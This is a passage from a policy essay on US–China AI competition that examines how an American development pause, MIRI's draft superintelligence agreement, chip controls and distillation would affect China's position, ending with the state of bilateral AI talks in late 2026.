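After six months, public comparisons would show China only two months behind, although its companies would have fallen further behind the private models. The gap with the private models would eventually approach 13 months. If Chinese companies could advance at full speed on their own, that gap would stay at seven months and the delay would gain the United States nothing. The gap would also widen less than the table shows if stolen weights or methods still reached China.

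With the delay, customers choosing between public models would find Chinese ones almost as good, at least for a while. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. Because the private models would keep getting stronger, the delay wouldn't give researchers more time before someone built a dangerous one.

### Catching up and overtaking

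Some of the best evidence on whether China could pass a stalled leader comes from Chinese executives who worry that copying will keep them behind. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division to stop distilling anyone else's models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to "truly surpass" the leader. According to Hindustan Times, he acknowledged that avoiding distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind.

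ByteDance can afford to forgo distillation because it earns money from other businesses. If Zhang was right that this weakens its models, distillation helps even a large, rich company. But his decision shows that at least one leading Chinese company is willing to accept weaker models for a time to develop its own methods.

ByteDance may have had another motive for the ban. AI Under Heaven cites a report in The Information that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House. The newsletter adds that ByteDance had already banned distillation of closed models in 2023, after distilling OpenAI's products. If employees followed that rule, the new ban mainly stopped them from distilling open-weight models, and its effect on ByteDance doesn't show how much the company had gained from Claude. But Zhang reportedly mentioned Claude by name, which suggests that the old rule may not have worked.

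Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that unless China moved from imitation to originality, it would "forever be a follower". A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. ChatGPT convinced Liang that language models were worth the effort.

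Chinese companies have since made important discoveries of their own, including DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory that attention needs. But AI Under Heaven argues that the companies mostly use these discoveries to build products like the American ones, which they tend to match four to six months later. Tang Jie of Z.ai thinks Chinese research has made models more efficient without developing the underlying principles, and he wants more work on raising the limit of what models can do.

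AI Under Heaven compares this with Soviet efforts to copy American computer chips. In *Chip War*, the historian Chris Miller argues that exact copying condemned the Soviet Union to second place. The comparison fits a race in which the leader keeps building better technology. Each Soviet copy was out of date because American companies had already built better chips, which wouldn't happen if American AI companies had stopped developing better models.

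A reader of the essay replied that China started as a follower in solar cells, robots and other industries, then tried to overtake the leaders. Those cases show that a country can begin by copying and later lead, but not how quickly it could do so in AI, where progress depends more on expensive experiments than on cheap manufacturing.

A Chinese company that passed the American models would probably slow down, because it could no longer wait for an American company to show which ideas worked and would have to spend more on failed experiments of its own. But Chinese companies have research teams that could continue the work, and they already use most of their research compute on things other than final training runs.

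AI Under Heaven points out that if a Chinese company copied a model that could improve itself, China might never need to copy an American model again. But researchers at Chinese companies told The Economist that such a system might depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation wouldn't have. Whether China slowed during a pause may therefore depend on whether American companies had built such a system before they stopped.

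### The case that China would continue alone

Chinese companies may follow American ones by choice, because following is cheap. That possibility is the best reason to expect China to keep advancing after an American halt. Measurements of Chinese dependence come from years when new American models kept arriving, so they reflect what companies chose to do under those conditions. If the models stopped arriving, companies could move people and chips into original research, as ByteDance has already begun to do.

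China has many of the researchers it would need. The Economist reports that more than half of the top AI researchers, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference, are of Chinese origin. Many of them work abroad, but 80,000 Hours says more and more are staying in China. Chinese companies also know that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason without copying solutions, because DeepSeek showed it with R1-Zero.

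American efforts to block distillation might make Chinese companies more independent by forcing them to develop alternatives sooner. The Economist warned that the United States could regret cutting them off. In the formula, *r*₀ could rise during a long slowdown, so a gap that looked stable in the first year might start to close later.

China might also pool its compute while the United States couldn't, a possibility Parrack raises. If the United States has nine times China's AI compute and the largest American company has a quarter of the American total, that company would have only 2.25 times as much as a project using all of China's AI chips. Under the square-root rule, China's independent speed would then be about two-thirds of that company's, instead of one-half. Pooling everything would leave no chips for customers, so Beijing would probably stop well short of that.

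There is little sign that China would choose to slow down. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal for pacing as fearmongering. He had paired it with calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which gave Chinese officials reason for suspicion. The article adds that China is building power plants much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects in early 2026. The extra electricity will help China only if it also has enough chips.

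Chinese companies would also have strong commercial reasons to continue. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and need new models to attract investment, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An American halt would give them a chance to sell the best model in the world. But because they depend on investment, a company that can't get enough chips for its next model may also fail to raise the money to keep going.

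The shortage of chips is therefore the strongest argument against China continuing at nearly full speed. It limits Chinese companies even if they have good ideas and no wish to copy. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026, rented foreign compute made up about a fifth of China's total and about a third of what was suitable for training the most advanced models. That third was equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100 chips. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The companies could get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

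The US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute (about 760 H100s' worth). ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would extend the American lead by about six months if the Commerce Department enforces it. Existing providers had about 90 days to get licences, and the department promised to judge each case separately but did not say how.

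Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said the company's model training would slow. Larger companies can draw on stockpiled Nvidia chips for a while. Middlemen may find new places to rent, such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also let in the many H200s that suppliers are reportedly holding in Hong Kong. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the analyst Zhang Yi expects acute pressure on model training in the short term but a faster move to Chinese chips.

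Domestic production can't yet replace those supplies. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western ones.

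An American halt could ease the shortage. 80,000 Hours notes that chips not sold to China now go to other buyers, mostly in the United States, because American companies don't have enough. If those companies stopped training larger models, they might buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would have more reason to press for sales to China. American companies could use the spare chips to serve customers instead, but if many of the chips reached China, the halt would speed up Chinese companies rather than slow them down, contrary to the dependence argument.

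## How the terms of a pause would change the outcome

Whether a pause helped China would depend largely on whether research on training methods continued, whether companies could release new open-weight models, whether Chinese developers could still use American models, and whether the compute limit fell as methods improved. Negotiators could set these terms to close the gap or preserve it.

### The MIRI draft agreement

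MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a full agreement with rules on most of these points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. The halt would last until developers could build such systems safely, which might take decades.

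| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Both countries passed the upper limit long ago. DeepSeek trained V3 with about three times as much compute as the limit allows. The largest Chinese language models used about 20 times the limit, and the largest American ones probably used over 100 times the limit. At V3's cost per operation, a training run at the limit would cost about $1.6 million.

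Most proposals for a shared limit would leave China room to advance, but this one would work more like a freeze. Both countries would keep their existing models, and neither could train another on the same scale.

Better methods could still close the gap eventually. If efficiency tripled each year, a new model trained at the limit would match today's largest Chinese models after about 2.7 years and today's largest American models after about 4.2 years. Both countries could train such a model, so most of the American lead would then be gone. The draft therefore also restricts research.

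To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at their theoretical peak. Inspectors could watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work.

Governments could also request an inspection of a suspected secret site, but the council that approves inspections would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree. Each could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also allows each country to use its own intelligence services.

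### Research on training methods

If companies could still publish their research, China would gain mainly from papers that revealed something American companies already knew. If research continued in secret, the United States would gain, because its companies have more chips for experiments. A rule that banned publication but not research would therefore be worse for China than one that allowed both.

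Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself in four areas:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across many small sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on specific uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

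The two chip rules would be hardest on China, which is far behind in chipmaking. If "advances" included catching up with techniques that foreign manufacturers already use, China would remain dependent on foreign chips. In return, the draft makes it easy for member countries to buy AI chips from each other. Beijing might not want that bargain, since it is trying to protect its own chipmakers.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. If efficiency triples each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor shrinks by two-thirds each year, until ordinary computers become a concern. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Finally, someone might find a different approach to AI that needs few chips.

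Governments could easily see whether people were still publishing, but would find it much harder to detect secret research. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They think intelligence agencies would notice a large project, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape attention.

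Inspectors would also check the code for every training run above 10²² FLOP against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

These checks could help China catch up. Developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data, and the coalition would share information about declared runs with both governments. Inspectors couldn't take files away, but they could remember what they saw. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Leaks would matter less if companies used only older methods in these small runs.

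Restricting research would also harm open science, and Scher and colleagues call it "controversial and normally a bad idea". US courts might also strike down such restrictions. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

Safety research would also become harder. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but officials would have to decide whether to allow safety work that may also make models more capable, such as better ways to train them to follow instructions. Researchers couldn't study problems that appear only in stronger models, although Scher and colleagues think those models are too dangerous to build.

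Political disputes already limit the exchange of research. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that several Chinese scientific organisations snubbed the 2026 NeurIPS conference after US sanctions led it to refuse papers from certain Chinese scholars.

### New open-weight models

A ban on new open-weight models would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies release most of the strongest ones and use them to win customers abroad. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di argues that China should use open models and low prices to gain commercial and political influence in other countries.

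Beijing's draft export rules suggest it may restrict some releases anyway. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that China's generosity with its models "was always temporary".

If developers kept releasing open models during a pause, China would learn little from the American ones unless they became much stronger. But if an American company published the weights of its best model, Chinese companies could match that model immediately without any training. A limit on training wouldn't prevent this, and the draft's article on training doesn't prohibit developers from publishing the weights of models they were allowed to train.

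A ban on public releases would be easy to check, since a model has to be available for download to count as public. Private sharing and theft would be harder to detect. Governments couldn't recall models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open, and accept that people will keep using them.

They would instead limit further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek probably used about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to turn V3 into R1, so the limit would have blocked that step. It would not stop smaller changes, such as the $426 retraining of a small Qwen model.

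A ban would harm science mainly by limiting researchers outside the large companies. They need open weights to study what happens inside a model, and a ban would leave them with increasingly old ones.

### Access to existing American models

Continued access would help China through distillation. Blocking it would help the United States, though perhaps by only a few months.

Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep selling their existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could cut off countries that refused to join, which would make access a reward for membership.

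The draft's compute limits would allow a lot of distillation. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is too little to require any approval. Training a model the size of V3 on the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns would take 3 to 9 × 10²² FLOP, which would require approval but is still below the limit for existing models.

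For larger training runs, inspectors could check the training data and reject a run that used a rival's outputs without permission. For smaller runs, governments would have to rely on American companies to detect suspicious customers, and China would have little reason to trust the companies' accusations. Blocking access would also shut out customers and safety researchers who did not intend to copy a model.

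### A compute limit that falls as methods improve

Governments could hold capability roughly steady by lowering the compute limit as fast as methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, they would need to cut the limit by two-thirds each year.

Which country gained would depend on where the limit started. In the earlier example, the limit starts at the compute of the best American model, and China begins with a tenth as much and doubles its compute each year. China reaches a fixed limit in about 40 months but a falling one in about 15, when the limit has dropped to about a quarter of its original level.

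Lowering the limit over time would make the pause safer but would let China catch up sooner. The MIRI draft is an exception because its limit starts below both countries' best models. Lowering that limit would keep new models weaker than those and preserve the gap between the two countries' best existing models.

The head of the coalition's technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A country that preferred the old limit could restore it by withholding approval. The two sides might also disagree about how much to lower the limit, because estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Inspectors could get some evidence of that growth by testing models from permitted training runs to see how much they had improved for the same compute.

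Monitoring would become more burdensome over time. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that much training in about a week. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, including many at universities. Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable to monitor consumer computers, so they want to stop efficiency from growing.

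### Objections and a milder proposal

One objection Scher and colleagues discuss to their plan is that the chips would still exist, so a country could leave the agreement and quickly begin a large training run. They think strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would prevent this. China might be less confident, because the United States has more chips and could pull ahead faster if the agreement collapsed.

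Another objection is that monitoring chips and researchers could give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would put far more power in the hands of a few people. They also accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which any American government would find hard to agree to.

The draft lets existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, they didn't seem able to advance AI research much. That assessment is now out of date, since companies use models in their research. If a pause allowed this use to continue, the United States would benefit more than China. Preventing it would require inspectors to monitor what people use AI for, which is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

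Amodei's September 2026 appeal to "pace the frontier" is much milder. According to news reports, it calls for companies to slow down, without a ban on research or a fixed compute limit. This would leave open science unrestricted and let developers do safety research on new models.

The appeal mainly affects one of the four terms, access to models. The crackdown on distillation and the tighter chip controls that Amodei also wants would deprive China of two ways to catch up while American companies kept advancing. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

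### What each government wants

American officials mostly want to protect the US lead. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay at the frontier. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying "We must stay ahead."

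President Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most measurements suggest, and ruled out sharing the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported these remarks. But in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

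Chinese officials talk about shared development and object to American restrictions. In July President Xi Jinping criticised the "overstretching" of national security concerns (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). That month China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Hajdari, it has 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States.

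Chinese commentators are more openly suspicious. In September an article in the state-run Global Times, reprinted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Fudan University analysts likewise think Washington's debate over chip sales is still about American dominance and keeping China from catching up.

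The American fear of losing the lead and the Chinese fear of containment are both reasonable, but they fit different terms:

| Terms of the pause | Likely effect | Fear it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limit at the American level, with open research and access to models | China catches up | American |
| The same, but the limit falls each year | China catches up sooner | American |
| Each country stops at its own level | The gap stays | Chinese |
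| American companies slow slightly while Washington tightens controls on chips and distillation | The gap stays or grows | Chinese |
| MIRI's low limit and research ban | The gap between existing models mostly stays | Chinese |

A country might accept terms that favoured its rival if it got something else in return. China, for example, might accept a freeze at its current level in exchange for reliable access to chips, but American officials would have to give up controls they are now tightening.

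### Where the US–China talks stand

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A year later, no second round of the AI talks had taken place, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025).

Before his September 2026 summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported.

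On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

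The two governments have not discussed any of the four terms, as far as published accounts show. Their exchange on testing comes closest, because longer tests could delay new models, but neither side has proposed a required delay. Washington has instead acted alone on chips, and it tightened its rules on remote access over Beijing's objections three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
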